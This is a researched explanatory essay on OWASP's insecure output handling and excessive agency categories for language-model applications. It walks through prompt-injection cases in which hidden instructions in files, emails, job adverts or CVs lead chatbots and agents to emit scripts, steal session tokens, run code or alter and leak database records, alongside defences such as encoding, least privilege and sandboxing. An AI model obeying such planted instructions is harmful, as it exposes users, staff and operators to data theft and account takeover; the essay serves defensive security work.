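# Insecure Output Handling and Excessive Agency: Old Application-Security Flaws in Language-Model Systems?

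## The two OWASP categories and the security principles behind them

Insecure output handling and excessive agency are two entries in the Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, a ranked list of security risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). OWASP is a volunteer organisation best known for its older Top 10 of web application flaws. Insecure output handling means passing a model's output to other software without adequate checking or encoding. Excessive agency means giving a model-based system too much functionality, permission or autonomy. Both would be familiar to programmers who have never worked with a language model, because web developers have defended against attacks through unchecked text since the 1990s, and the advice to give programs as little power as possible is even older.

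OWASP's contributors anticipated the complaint that their list repeats old flaws. In version 1.1, OWASP (2023) conceded that the list "shares DNA" with the organisation's other lists but said that "we do not simply reiterate these vulnerabilities". The contributors wanted to find out how conventional flaws behave differently in applications that use language models, and how developers must adapt the traditional fixes. Judging whether the list does more than repeat old flaws requires some knowledge of how these applications work and what the traditional fixes do.

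### How a language-model application works

A language model takes in text and returns text. Suppose a shop builds an assistant that answers questions about orders. When a customer types a question, ordinary code assembles a prompt, a single block of text containing the developer's instructions, the customer's question and often material the program has fetched, such as order records or a web page. The model returns a reply, but it cannot open a file or display anything on a screen, so the surrounding program has to handle the reply.

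Often the program displays the reply in a browser, but it may instead put it in a database query or pass it to a shell, the program that runs typed commands. Security engineers call the component that receives and interprets the text a sink.

A tool is a function that the model can call through the surrounding program, such as one that sends an email or queries a database. The developer describes the available tools to the model, and the model's reply can then contain a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. The program reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the next prompt. An agent is the whole program when it repeats this cycle with the model choosing each action. OWASP's 2025 pages call a tool an "extension", and the 2023 list mostly uses "plugin".

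Much of the text in a prompt may come from strangers, and it can make a model follow instructions that its developer or user did not intend. The software developer Simon Willison named this problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), a day after Riley Goodside posted examples using GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Goodside's first prompt asked for a French translation of a short passage, but the passage contained its own instruction, and the model followed that instead.

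In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the rogue instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction arrives in a document, web page or message that the program adds to the prompt, so the attacker needs no access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows it. The NCSC's *Exercise caution building off LLMs* describes a hypothetical bank assistant that can answer questions about an account and also act on it. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with a hidden instruction in the reference field. When the customer later asks about the month's spending, the model processes the reference, and the assistant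 sends the customer's money to the attacker.

The bank's customer did nothing unusual in that case. The harm required both a stranger's text in the prompt and an assistant that could move money based on a model's reply. OWASP lists prompt injection separately, as its first entry, and the two categories discussed here concern what happens after the model replies.

### OWASP's definitions

Insecure output handling entered the 2023 list as LLM02. Version 0.9, a draft that OWASP (2023) circulated for comment, had defined it as "a type of prompt injection vulnerability". The contributors had dropped that wording by version 1.1, which was sensible because a program can mishandle a reply that nobody has tampered with. The new definition refers to "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling of the outputs" before they pass to other components. OWASP reasons that anyone who can influence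 the prompt can influence the reply. A program that acts on the reply without checking it therefore gives that person indirect access to whatever the program can do.

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* renumbers the earlier entry and changes "insecure" to "improper", but keeps the core definition nearly word for word. It adds examples of database queries, file paths and email templates that a program builds from model output. It also adds remedies, including parameterised queries and encoding suited to each destination. All of these additions could have appeared in a web security manual written before language models.

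| | 2023 list (version 1.1) | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Output handling | LLM02, Insecure Output Handling | LLM05, Improper Output Handling |
| Excessive agency | LLM08 | LLM06 |
| LLM09 | Overreliance | Misinformation |

The 2026 edition puts excessive agency third and improper output handling last, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

Excessive agency kept its name when it moved from LLM08 to LLM06. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" lead to damaging actions, whatever made the model go wrong. The cause may be an attacker's injection, a badly worded request, a weak model or a hallucination (a confident falsehood). Unlike most entries in a security catalogue, the category therefore covers accidents as well as attacks.

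OWASP traces excessive agency to one or more of three root causes, all of which can occur in an assistant that works with a user's documents.

- *Excessive functionality*: the assistant only has to read documents, but the developer has installed a ready-made tool that can also change and delete them.
- *Excessive permissions*: the tool offers nothing except reading, but it logs in to the document store with an account that can open every employee's files.
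- *Excessive autonomy*: deleting documents is part of the job, and the assistant deletes them without asking the user to confirm.

Functionality and permissions are easy to confuse. Functionality is what the tool's code can do, while permissions are what the system behind it allows the tool's account to do. If a developer removes the delete function but keeps an account that is allowed to delete data, any other tool that uses the account still has that permission.

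OWASP's main scenario shows how the causes combine. A personal assistant program summarises a user's incoming email, using a mail tool that can also send messages. An attacker emails the user a message with a hidden instruction, and the agent searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. OWASP suggests that the developer could prevent this by choosing a tool that only reads mail, connecting to the mail service with read-only permission, or requiring the user to review each outgoing message and press "send". None of these measures stops the injection itself. The model could still request that the mail be forwarded, but the request would fail or wait for the user's approval.

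### Where the boundaries lie

OWASP's 2025 entry on excessive agency separates the two categories in a single sentence, which assigns "insufficient scrutiny of LLM outputs" to output handling, still under its old name, "Insecure Output Handling". A workable test is whether the output contained something its sink should never have interpreted. If a reply carries markup that a browser runs as a script, the program failed to neutralise it, and the flaw is insecure output handling. A request to forward an email, with a valid address and message body, contains nothing for a filter to neutralise. The flaw there is excessive agency, because the agent had the power to send the email.

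Some of OWASP's own examples do not fit neatly into one category. In one example under output handling, a user asks a chat feature to write a database query that deletes every table, and the database runs it. The query is valid and does what the user asked, so the problem is better diagnosed as excessive agency, because the database account has too much permission. Output handling also covers model output fed straight into a shell, while excessive agency covers a tool that should run one shell command but accepts others. Real incidents are likely to involve both categories too.

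OWASP defines overreliance as too much trust in the accuracy or appropriateness of a model's output. The typical victim is a person who believes a false answer. Output handling, by contrast, concerns software that processes an answer before anyone can decide whether to believe it. Here too, an example has changed categories. OWASP's 2023 examples of overreliance included a developer who installs a software package that the model invented. By 2025 OWASP had moved a version of this example to improper output handling.

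### Data mistaken for instructions

Many famous software flaws occur because a program executes data as instructions. David C includes cross-site scripting, SQL injection and buffer overflows among them. The remedies relevant here are those for cross-site scripting and SQL injection.

Cross-site scripting (XSS) lets attacker-influenced text run as a script in another person's browser session. Web pages are text in which certain characters mark where instructions begin. If a site copies visitors' comments into its pages unchanged, a visitor can submit a comment that contains a script, and later readers' browsers will run it. The script has the reader's access to the site, so it may steal data or impersonate the reader.

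The standard remedy is output encoding, which rewrites special characters so that the sink displays them and does not execute them. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* lists five characters to replace when text goes between ordinary HTML tags: the ampersand, the two angle brackets, and the double and single quotation marks. Take a harmless line of text in which the `<b>` tags mean "bold":

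```
<b>Soup</b> & bread
```

Inserted into a page as it stands, it makes the browser print "Soup" in bold, and the tags disappear. The encoded version is:

```
&lt;b&gt;Soup&lt;/b&gt; &amp; bread
```

Now the browser shows the line exactly as the author typed it, including the angle brackets. A script would also appear as text instead of running.

Encoding has limits that matter for chatbots. The right encoding depends on the destination, because browsers parse HTML, JavaScript, style sheets and web addresses by different rules, and in some positions no encoding is safe. Encoding also destroys formatting, so where users need headings or bold type, OWASP recommends sanitisation, in which a library removes only the dangerous markup. A site can add a Content Security Policy, which lists the sources from which the browser may load content. OWASP treats this as a second layer of defence because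 it is easy to misconfigure.

SQL injection is the equivalent flaw in databases. Programs address most databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program builds a query by inserting a visitor's input directly into the SQL. SQL uses the apostrophe to mark the end of a piece of text, so if a customer enters the name O'Brien, the database reads the name as "O", tries to interpret "Brien" as a command, and returns an error. An attacker who carefully chooses the characters after the apostrophe can run their own command.

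A parameterised query removes the ambiguity. The developer writes the SQL first, with a placeholder where the value will go, as in this line from OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

The program sends the name separately, and the database looks for a user whose name matches the whole string, whatever characters it contains. This protection doesn't depend on spotting bad input, but the developer must write the query in advance. A placeholder can stand only for a value, so table and column names need a list of permitted choices. OWASP strongly discourages the alternative of escaping, which means marking the special characters in the input one by one, because escaping is not guaranteed to stop every attack. The 2025 entry on improper output handling nonetheless suggests "SQL escaping" in one item, before recommending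 parameterised queries, the better option, in the next.

A prompt has no equivalent of the placeholder in a parameterised query. A database engine handles commands and values separately, but a language model, as David C explains, only ever predicts the next token from the text so far, and the developer's instructions and a stranger's CV reach it in the same form. Developers can mark off untrusted text with tags, train models to prioritise the developer's instructions, or scan for suspicious content. These measures lower the odds of a successful injection, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nothing will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection. Willison (2022) had already said much the same in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, four days after coining the term. He wrote "I know how to beat XSS, and SQL injection", but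 did not know how to beat prompt injection.

So the old confusion of data with instructions can occur both when text enters the model and when the model's output reaches another program. The first case has no complete fix. In the second, the receiving program is usually a browser or a database, for which established defenses exist. For example, an encoder replaces an angle bracket in the same way whether a person or a model produced it. OWASP's first piece of advice on output handling is likewise that developers should treat the model "as any other user" and check its output before other functions act on it.

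### Four principles from 1975

The remedies for excessive agency come from a different tradition: work on computers shared by many people, where one user's program must not reach another user's files. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, sets out eight design principles. Saltzer and Schroeder offered these as warnings rather than absolute rules, at a time when nobody had a complete method for building large systems without flaws. Four of the eight apply directly to agents.

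Least privilege requires every program and user to work with the fewest permissions needed for the job. For Saltzer and Schroeder, its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a permission. OWASP's advice on functionality and permissions applies this principle to tools. For example, an agent that recommends products may need to read only one table of a database. It should not be able to access other tables or change anything, and the database itself should enforce those limits.

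Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". OWASP borrows the principle by name. It tells developers to put the check in the system that receives the request, and not to rely on the model to decide whether an action is allowed. By this standard, a sentence in the prompt forbidding the model to delete records is no check at all, because nothing examines the request once the model has produced it. Saltzer and Schroeder add that the principle requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Agents make that hard. After an agent has processed twenty emails and asked to send a reply, the mail server sees only the user's account. Nothing in the request shows which of the twenty senders, if any, brought it about. (A privileged program that a less privileged party induces to misuse its authority is known as a confused deputy.)

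Fail-safe defaults means that a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965, argue that a forgotten permission soon comes to light because it stops someone's legitimate work, while a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. A short list of permitted tools follows the principle, but a filter that searches prompts for known attack phrases violates it. David C warns against relying on such filters because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

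Separation of privilege means requiring two keys instead of one. Saltzer and Schroeder took the idea from Roger Needham, and their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and the launch of nuclear weapons. When the keys are held separately, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" can open the lock. OWASP's remedy for excessive autonomy, human approval of high-impact actions, applies this principle by giving one key to the agent and the other to the user. This protects the user only if the two keys are independent. OWASP warned in 2023 that a compromised model may hide or alter information before the user sees it. An approval screen should therefore show the actual recipient and message from the program's own records, since the model's summary could be part of the deception.

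Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguished protection from preventing mistakes. They considered a safeguard that users can deliberately bypass a poor choice against another user's systematic attack, though it may still be worth having if few people will bypass it by accident. Training a model to resist injected instructions looks like a safeguard of this kind. It may make accidental bad actions rare, but an attacker can keep rewording the instructions until something works. Excessive agency covers both accidents and attacks, so a safeguard that is adequate against accidents can still be nearly worthless against attacks.

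Every public incident involving these systems raises the same three questions. The first is whether a sink interpreted text it should have treated as data, or an agent held power it did not need. The second is which older remedy applies, and the third is whether that remedy still works when one of the components is a language model. The parameterised query sets the standard for the third question, because it prevents injection whatever a visitor types. Similarly, an older remedy fully carries over to a model-based system if it works whatever text the model produces, rather than only when the model behaves as the developer hoped.

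## Chatbots whose replies ran as scripts in the browser

In late 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found a cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw in the chat website of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, without typing any attack code. He describes the flaw in *DeepSeek AI*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He asked the chatbot for a list of the short strings that testers use to probe for XSS, and DeepSeek's newly released reasoning model supplied it. The web page inserted the reply as live markup, so his browser ran one of the strings instead of displaying it.

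### From a stranger's document to a user's account

An attacker gains very little by running a script in their own browser, so they need a way into someone else's conversation. DeepSeek provided one by letting users upload documents for analysis. Rehberger prepared a text file with instructions for the model to write a script in its reply. He disguised the script in the file because web firewalls and many models reject obvious attack strings. The attack then took four steps.

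1. A user uploads the file and asks the model to process it.
2. The model follows the file's instruction and restores the script in its reply.
3. The page inserts the reply as markup, and the browser runs the script with the same access as DeepSeek's own code.
4. The script reads the user's session token from the browser's storage.

A session token is a string that shows a site that the user has already logged in. Rehberger found that anyone with a user's DeepSeek token could take over the session without the password. His demonstration displayed the token on screen but did not send it anywhere.

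DeepSeek seemed to have no channel for security reports, so Rehberger used the app's "Contact Us" feature. The company exchanged a few messages with him and fixed the flaw a day later. His post does not describe the fix, but the usual one is a small change to the page's code that makes it encode or sanitise each reply before displaying it, with no change to the model.

### A support agent's session at Lenovo

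The following year, researchers at the news site Cybernews found a similar flaw in Lena, a customer-service chatbot that Lenovo had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a single 400-character message that began with a question about a laptop and then told Lena how to format the answer. The answer contained markup that made the browser send its session cookies, which do the same job as DeepSeek's token, to a server an attacker controlled.

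Lenovo's server also saved the answer in the chat history. If the customer asked for a human, a support agent would open the conversation, and the markup would run again in the agent's browser. An attacker could use the agent's cookies to log in to the support system as that agent and perhaps read other customers' chats. Cybernews suggests that an attacker might have been able to run commands on Lenovo's machines, but its researchers did not try this. A script in a web page normally cannot do it without another flaw.

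The researchers reported the flaw on 22 July 2025, the day they found it. Lenovo acknowledged the report on 6 August and had mitigated the flaw by 18 August, according to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot*. CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo’s “People-Pleasing” AI Chatbot* notes that it is unclear whether anyone exploited the flaw before then.

The two flaws put different people at risk. DeepSeek's exposed users who uploaded a document from an attacker they didn't know, so a cautious user could have avoided it. Lenovo's let a customer attack an employee who was doing an ordinary part of the job, and the damage could then have spread to other customers who had never seen the malicious message. In web-security terms, DeepSeek's flaw was *reflected*, because the script came straight back in the reply, and Lenovo's was *stored*, because the server kept the script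 and delivered it later.

Stored flaws matter in chat products because staff often read what customers and chatbots have written. Discourse, a widely used program for running web forums, had one in a feature that uses a model to help triage posts. According to *CVE-2026-27740 Detail*, which the US National Vulnerability Database published in March 2026, Discourse displayed the model's raw output in the queue where staff review flagged posts. A forum member could use prompt injection to make the model write a script, which then ran in a moderator's or administrator's browser. The entry classes this as ordinary cross-site scripting.

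Escape, a company that sells automated security testing, reports finding the same stored cross-site scripting flaw in the chat products of two unrelated, unnamed companies, weeks apart. Attackers put the script into their own conversations, but Escape says it can harm others too, because customers share transcripts by link and escalate chats to support. An administrator who opens one of these chats usually has more privileges than the person who wrote it.

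### Terminals and the choice of encoding

Like a browser, a terminal, the window in which programmers type commands, can act on the text it displays. It prints most characters as they are but interprets certain control characters as instructions. The Escape character, for example, can begin a sequence that changes the text's colour or moves the cursor. In 2024 Leon Derczynski described how language models can produce these characters, and a week later Rehberger tested the consequences in Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa*.

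Rehberger wrote a small command-line program that sent a file or web page to GPT-4o and printed the model's summary. When the page contained hidden instructions, the model added control sequences to its summary, and the terminal changed colour, beeped and cleared the screen. Other sequences wrote to the user's clipboard, and in some terminals pasting that text could run a command. On a Mac, the Terminal app could leak information by looking up a web address that contained it. Because Rehberger wrote the program as a demonstration, the finding shows what could go wrong in a careless tool, but not how common such tools are.

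The remedy is again output encoding, but HTML encoding would do nothing here, because the Escape character is not one of the five characters it replaces. Rehberger's fix uses caret notation, which prints each control character as a visible pair. Take a line that tells a terminal to show "Soup" in bold. After encoding, it reads:

```
^[[1mSoup^[[0m
```

The `^[` at each end stands for an Escape character that the terminal can no longer act on. Caret notation would be useless in a browser because it leaves angle brackets unchanged.

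| Where the text is going | Characters to neutralise | Encoded form |
|---|---|---|
| Between ordinary HTML tags | Ampersand, angle brackets, quotation marks | HTML codes, such as `&lt;` |
| A value within a web address | Characters that have a role in addresses | Percent codes, such as `%26` |
| A terminal | Escape and other control characters | Caret notation, such as `^[` |

Sometimes a value passes through two interpreters. For instance, if a program puts a customer's search term into a link, OWASP recommends encoding the term first for the web address and then for the HTML attribute that holds the address.

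*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, calls the terminal flaw challenging to fix in general because agents may produce HTML, Markdown or control codes, and people may view them in browsers, terminals or text viewers. This variety would be a serious problem for a single filter attached to the model, which cannot determine where each reply will be displayed. It is much less serious if each program encodes text just before displaying it, as OWASP advises for web pages. A reply sent to both a web page and a terminal is then encoded differently for each, without any coordination between the two programs.

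### Why the model's intentions don't matter

Rehberger's first request to DeepSeek is a good test of encoding because nobody had attacked anything. He asked for a list and the model gave him an accurate one. A filter that judged intent could not have distinguished this reply from a malicious one, since the same text is harmless if the page displays it but becomes an attack if the page runs it. Encoding depends only on where the text will be used, and it would have let the page show Rehberger exactly the list he asked for.

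The flaw also occurs when a person writes the text instead of a model. OSV's *CVE-2026-24399* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes how ChatterMate, a chatbot framework, could run scripts that a person had typed into the chat. Encoding the message before displaying it would stop this attack, as it would the one on DeepSeek.

Checking input is less effective when a model generates the output. In a classic XSS attack, the visitor submits the script, so an input filter may catch it. With a chatbot, the model itself generates the malicious content, as Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*. Rehberger's first request was plain English and contained no markup. Cybernews recommends both restricting the characters users may type and cleaning the chatbot's output, but the character restriction would not have stopped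 that request. Even before chatbots, filtering input was a weaker defence than cleaning output, partly because, as Microsoft (2026) points out, a program may later reuse the data in a context the filter did not anticipate.

Developers can also tell the model in its prompt never to write scripts. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) gives some idea of how reliable such rules are, although its experiment concerned a different web flaw. The researchers built a mock concert-ticket site whose assistant could fetch web pages, then tried to make the assistant fetch private addresses inside the site's own server. In ten trials of each attack, the four direct attacks always succeeded against Llama 3.3 70B and never against GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6.

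The researchers then added a list of permitted addresses to the prompt and told the model to refuse all others. These rules stopped every direct attack on all seven models in the study. An instruction planted in a concert review still worked on Llama in ten trials out of ten, up from six without the rules. The review used against the rules included extra text designed to defeat them, so the increase does not show that the rules backfired. A site that relies on such rules could become vulnerable when its owner switches models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian consider checks in the application's own code the most important protection, because those checks work whether or not the model obeys its instructions.

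Singh and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that because language models are probabilistic, it is difficult to ensure that other software always interprets their output safely. This argument is persuasive when software must act on the output, for example by running code the model has written. It is much less so when a page only has to display text, because the encoder applies the same rules to every reply, however unlikely.

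### Formatting without scripts

Chat products usually need sanitisation as well as encoding, because models format their replies in Markdown, which the page converts to HTML. Markdown marks bold type with asterisks and headings with hash signs, but it can also contain HTML written directly, so a script in the model's reply can get into the page unless the converter blocks it.

The two companies in Escape's report used a common conversion library that displays such HTML as plain text by default. Both then added a plug-in that turns it back into working HTML, without a sanitiser to remove the dangerous parts. Escape suggests that most teams could delete the plug-in and keep their tables, links and code blocks.

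Some products do need HTML. Like early web forums and webmail, they must show strangers' formatted messages without running strangers' scripts. The solution is still an allowlist, with which a sanitiser keeps only the elements and attributes that the developer has declared safe. A list of forbidden items would violate the principle of fail-safe defaults. The library used by Escape's two companies had a list of attributes to check, which included the addresses in links and images but omitted an attribute that could contain a whole document.

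Sanitisers fail in ways familiar from older software. AnythingLLM, a program for chatting with a collection of documents, sanitised the model's text everywhere except in chart captions. NVD's *CVE-2026-41318 Detail*, from April 2026, explains that an attacker could plant an instruction in a shared document and have a script run for every other user who opened the conversation. This is a failure of complete mediation, since one unchecked path let an attacker bypass the checks on all the others.

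Open WebUI, another chat program, ran its sanitiser too early. OSV's *GHSA-gf5m-wcrh-7928* describes how the sanitiser passed a piece of Markdown that contained no angle brackets, and the converter then turned it into a link that could run a script. The text came from a field where people describe a model, so this flaw, too, did not require a model to write anything. OSV's *CVE-2026-70492* (2026) records a separate flaw in the code that handled mathematical formulas. When a formula crashed the renderer in a particular way, the fallback code inserted the formula into the page without encoding it.

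Chat interfaces often display a reply piece by piece as the model produces it, so a sanitiser that waits for the complete text may start after the browser has already processed the dangerous part. Escape also describes how developers end up putting sanitisers in the wrong place. A sanitiser at the end of the process may strip out diagrams or formulas that users want, so a developer moves it earlier until the feature works again, where it no longer protects anything.

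Even a well-placed sanitiser needs updates. DOMPurify, the sanitiser OWASP recommends, was the subject of two advisories on 15 June 2026, listed in CIRCL's *CWE-79* and GCVE's *CWE-79*. Both described flaws in a mode that cleans existing page elements in place, and either flaw could leave a working script behind.

Developers can make all of these repairs without improving the model's behavior. They have to find and protect every place where their software displays a reply, which is tedious but was equally necessary for forum posts. "Old flaw, new name" is a fair description of flaws of this kind. But with an allowlist, the developer must still decide what counts as safe, and an image that looks harmless can send data to a stranger's server as soon as the browser loads it, without any script.

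## Applications that run code and database queries written by a model

Some applications run a model's reply as a program instead of just displaying it. LangChain, a popular open-source toolkit for building language-model applications, did this in a component that answered mathematics questions. Language models of the time were unreliable at arithmetic, so the component prompted the model to write a few lines of Python to calculate the answer, then ran them and returned the result.

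Wiz's *CVE-2023-29374* explains that the component used Python's built-in `exec` function, which runs whatever Python it receives. Besides doing arithmetic, Python can delete files and connect to other computers, so anyone who could get the model to write the right code could do these things too. *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes a hypothetical maths website with the same design. An attacker words a question so that the model writes code to encrypt a connected database or return its contents.

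The flaw's entry in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), is dated 5 April 2023 and covers LangChain versions up to 0.0.131. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists its severity as 9.8 out of 10 in *CVE-2023-29374* (2023).

Later versions of LangChain pass the model's text to NumExpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions, instead of to `exec`. The model can still write anything, but text that is not a numerical expression should produce an error, so the repair doesn't depend on recognising malicious Python. The developers could switch to a much less powerful interpreter because a calculator needs very little of what Python offers.

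### How LLMSmith searched for similar flaws

Many applications need more than a calculator. A program that analyses a spreadsheet, for example, may need loops, charts and dozens of functions. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) looked for flaws in toolkits that run code written by a model. Remote code execution (RCE) lets an outsider run code of their choice on someone else's machine.

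Their tool, LLMSmith, traced function calls backwards through the source code of 11 toolkits. It started from functions that execute code, such as `exec`, and repeatedly looked for callers until it reached a function that an application developer would use directly. It found 51 of these call chains in under a minute, and the researchers checked them by hand.

Researchers found 20 vulnerabilities in the toolkits. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and the other let an attacker read and write files. The toolkits' developers confirmed 17, and 13 received CVE numbers. An attacker could exploit three of the vulnerabilities without a prompt, by using a doctored file or sending a request directly to the server.

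The researchers next tested 51 public web applications. They found 24 through source code on GitHub and most of the other 27 through app directories. A chatbot may give a plausible result without running any code, so the researchers first asked for calculations that a model could hardly do unaided, such as a cryptographic hash, and then tried system commands. They successfully attacked 17 applications, 16 by running code and one through its database. In 14 cases, an attacker could have taken full control of the server.

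The researchers had chosen applications that seemed likely to be vulnerable, so the finding that a third were vulnerable cannot be generalised to all language-model applications. Seven of the 16 code-execution attacks succeeded only after the researchers used prompts to override the model's instructions or refusals, so those safeguards delayed the attacks but did not prevent them. Of the 34 applications where the attacks failed, 13 malfunctioned and ten could not run code. The researchers credited only two with protecting the server from the code, which both did by running it in the visitor's browser.

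### A chatbot with access to the database

Applications that let a model write SQL have much the same problem. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) studied LangChain's database chatbot. The chatbot used a model to turn a user's question into SQL, ran the query, and passed the results back to the model to phrase as an answer. The researchers built a mock job-advert site around the chatbot and gave its database account permission to read and change everything, so that the model would be the only safeguard.

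With LangChain's default prompt, the chatbot would delete a table, change a record or list every user's details if someone simply asked. The researchers then added rules to the prompt that forbade changes to the data and restricted users to their own records. The model refused crude requests to change the data but complied with a more elaborate prompt. Users could still get other people's records by claiming to be them. Both attacks worked in all 30 attempts against GPT-3.5.

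In two more attacks, an employer could hide instructions in a job description, and the model would process them when a job-seeker asked about vacancies. In one, the chatbot told the job-seeker that there were no vacancies. In the other, the chatbot changed a user's email address to the attacker's, which could let the attacker take over the account. This second attack required a chatbot that could run several queries for one question.

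The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Two were too unreliable to run the multi-query chatbot. Nearly all the attacks worked on the other five, although GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate. All seven models are now old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current ones. The tests of defences remain more relevant, because some of those defences do not depend on the model.

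Pedro and colleagues tested four defences on a bookshop application:

- A read-only database role. A role is a named set of permissions, and this one let the chatbot read data but not change it.
- Query rewriting, in which a program adds conditions to the model's SQL so that it returns only the rows the user may see.
- A guard, which is a second model that checks query results for hidden instructions before the main model receives them.
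- Preloading, which puts the user's own records in the prompt so that the chatbot need not query the database for them.

| Defence | User deletes or changes data | User reads other people's data | Hidden instruction falsifies an answer | Hidden instruction changes an email address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only role | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Query rewriting | Not stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
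| Guard model | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Preloading | Not stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The four defences together stopped every attack in the study, but they are not equally dependable. The guard is a language model, so an attacker may be able to inject instructions into it as well, and Pedro and colleagues consider it only a partial defence. It also added about 0.4 seconds to each question, while query rewriting took less than two milliseconds. But the guard was the only defence that caught the false answer about vacancies. In that attack, the chatbot ran a harmless query on data the job-seeker was allowed to read, and the model's answer then misstated the results.

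### Second-order injection

The attacks through job adverts resemble second-order SQL injection, an older flaw in which harmful text is stored before it reaches an interpreter. Suppose a customer named O'Brien registers with a shop. The registration page uses a parameterised query, so the database stores the name correctly. Later, a reporting program reads the name and pastes it into a new query, because its programmer assumed that data in the company's own database was safe. The apostrophe then ends the quoted string early, as in ordinary SQL injection.

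MITRE makes the same comparison in *CWE-1426*, an entry in its catalogue of the mistakes that cause vulnerabilities. According to the entry, many flaws attributed to prompt injection look like ordinary injection, except that the text reaches the vulnerable component from a model instead of directly from an attacker. In both kinds of attack, the programmer trusts text because of its immediate source and overlooks who influenced it earlier.

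Sometimes the older remedy still works. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an application that passed a model's reply to a template engine, which is software that fills in the blanks in web pages. The application mistakenly supplied the reply as the template, so the engine executed any commands in it. The application didn't need to run the reply, so the developer could have written a fixed template and inserted the reply as a value.

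A database chatbot differs from the reporting program because it is meant to run what the model writes. The programmer who wrote the reporting program's query knew which part was the customer's name, so a placeholder would have solved the problem. When a model writes the whole query, the programmer has no fixed query to put a placeholder in. Inspecting the input can't replace placeholders, because a model can turn a job advert written in plain English into a SQL command.

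### Answering a sales question safely

Suppose the northern sales manager of a company asks an assistant for the five best-selling products in March. The model writes this query:

```sql
SELECT product, SUM(amount) AS total
FROM sales
WHERE sold_on >= '2026-03-01' AND sold_on < '2026-04-01'
GROUP BY product
ORDER BY total DESC
LIMIT 5;
```

A developer who followed OWASP's advice to use parameterised queries could replace the two dates with placeholders, but the model's output would still determine the table, the columns and the calculation. Encoding the whole query would prevent the database from running it. A syntax check would not help much, because a query that lists everyone's salary is also valid SQL.

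One solution is for the developer to write the query in advance:

```sql
SELECT product, SUM(amount) AS total
FROM sales
WHERE sold_on >= ? AND sold_on < ? AND region = ?
GROUP BY product
ORDER BY total DESC
LIMIT 5;
```

The model now picks this template from a list and supplies the dates. Whatever instructions reach the model, it cannot use the template to delete anything or open another table. The program should take the region from the manager's login, because an attacker might get the model to supply a different one. With those precautions, the parameterised query works as well as it did before language models. But the assistant can't answer a question about returned goods until someone writes a template for it. The model may also supply the wrong month, and the database cannot detect the mistake.

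If the company wants answers to questions nobody anticipated, the model has to write the SQL and the database has to limit what that SQL can do. A read-only role would block a command to delete the sales table, but it would not protect the salary table if the role could read it. The developer should therefore grant access only to the tables the assistant needs. A badly written query could still slow the database down for everyone, so the developer should also limit how long queries can run.

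Table permissions also can't keep the northern manager from seeing southern sales if both are in the same table. For this, the company needs row-level access rules. Pedro and colleagues' rewriting program enforces them by replacing each protected table with a smaller query that selects only the permitted rows. In the sales example, the second line would become:

```sql
FROM (SELECT * FROM sales WHERE region = 'North') AS permitted_sales
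```

The rest of the model's query then runs on northern sales alone, even if it was written to cover all sales. The rewriting program must recognise every way a query can refer to the table, or some queries will avoid the restriction. PostgreSQL, the database in the study, can apply row-level rules itself, which is usually safer. With either method, the application must set the user's identity somewhere that the model's SQL cannot change. Row-level rules don't prevent misuse of the rows that the manager may see, and they don't stop a query from deleting those rows unless the role is also read-only.

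### What a sandbox adds

The manager might next ask for a chart, and the model would write Python code to draw it. Database permissions don't restrict what that code does to the server, so the code should run in a sandbox, an environment that limits a program's access to files, networks and computing power. Liu and colleagues recommend sandboxing the code and giving it the lowest possible privileges, but their tests show that sandboxes vary greatly in strength.

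PandasAI, a toolkit for querying data in plain English, had its own sandbox that allowed only certain keywords and functions. The researchers escaped it using standard Python features. LlamaIndex, another toolkit, patched a code-execution flaw, but the researchers bypassed the patch through a third-party library. Lists of forbidden or permitted words offer poor protection in a language like Python, which has many ways to do the same thing.

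Auto-GPT, an early agent program, ran each piece of code in a separate container, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. LLMSmith found no exploitable vulnerability there, but other researchers had previously escaped the container by overwriting a file that configured it. Running the code in the user's browser also protects the server, but the page can load slowly and fewer Python libraries are available.

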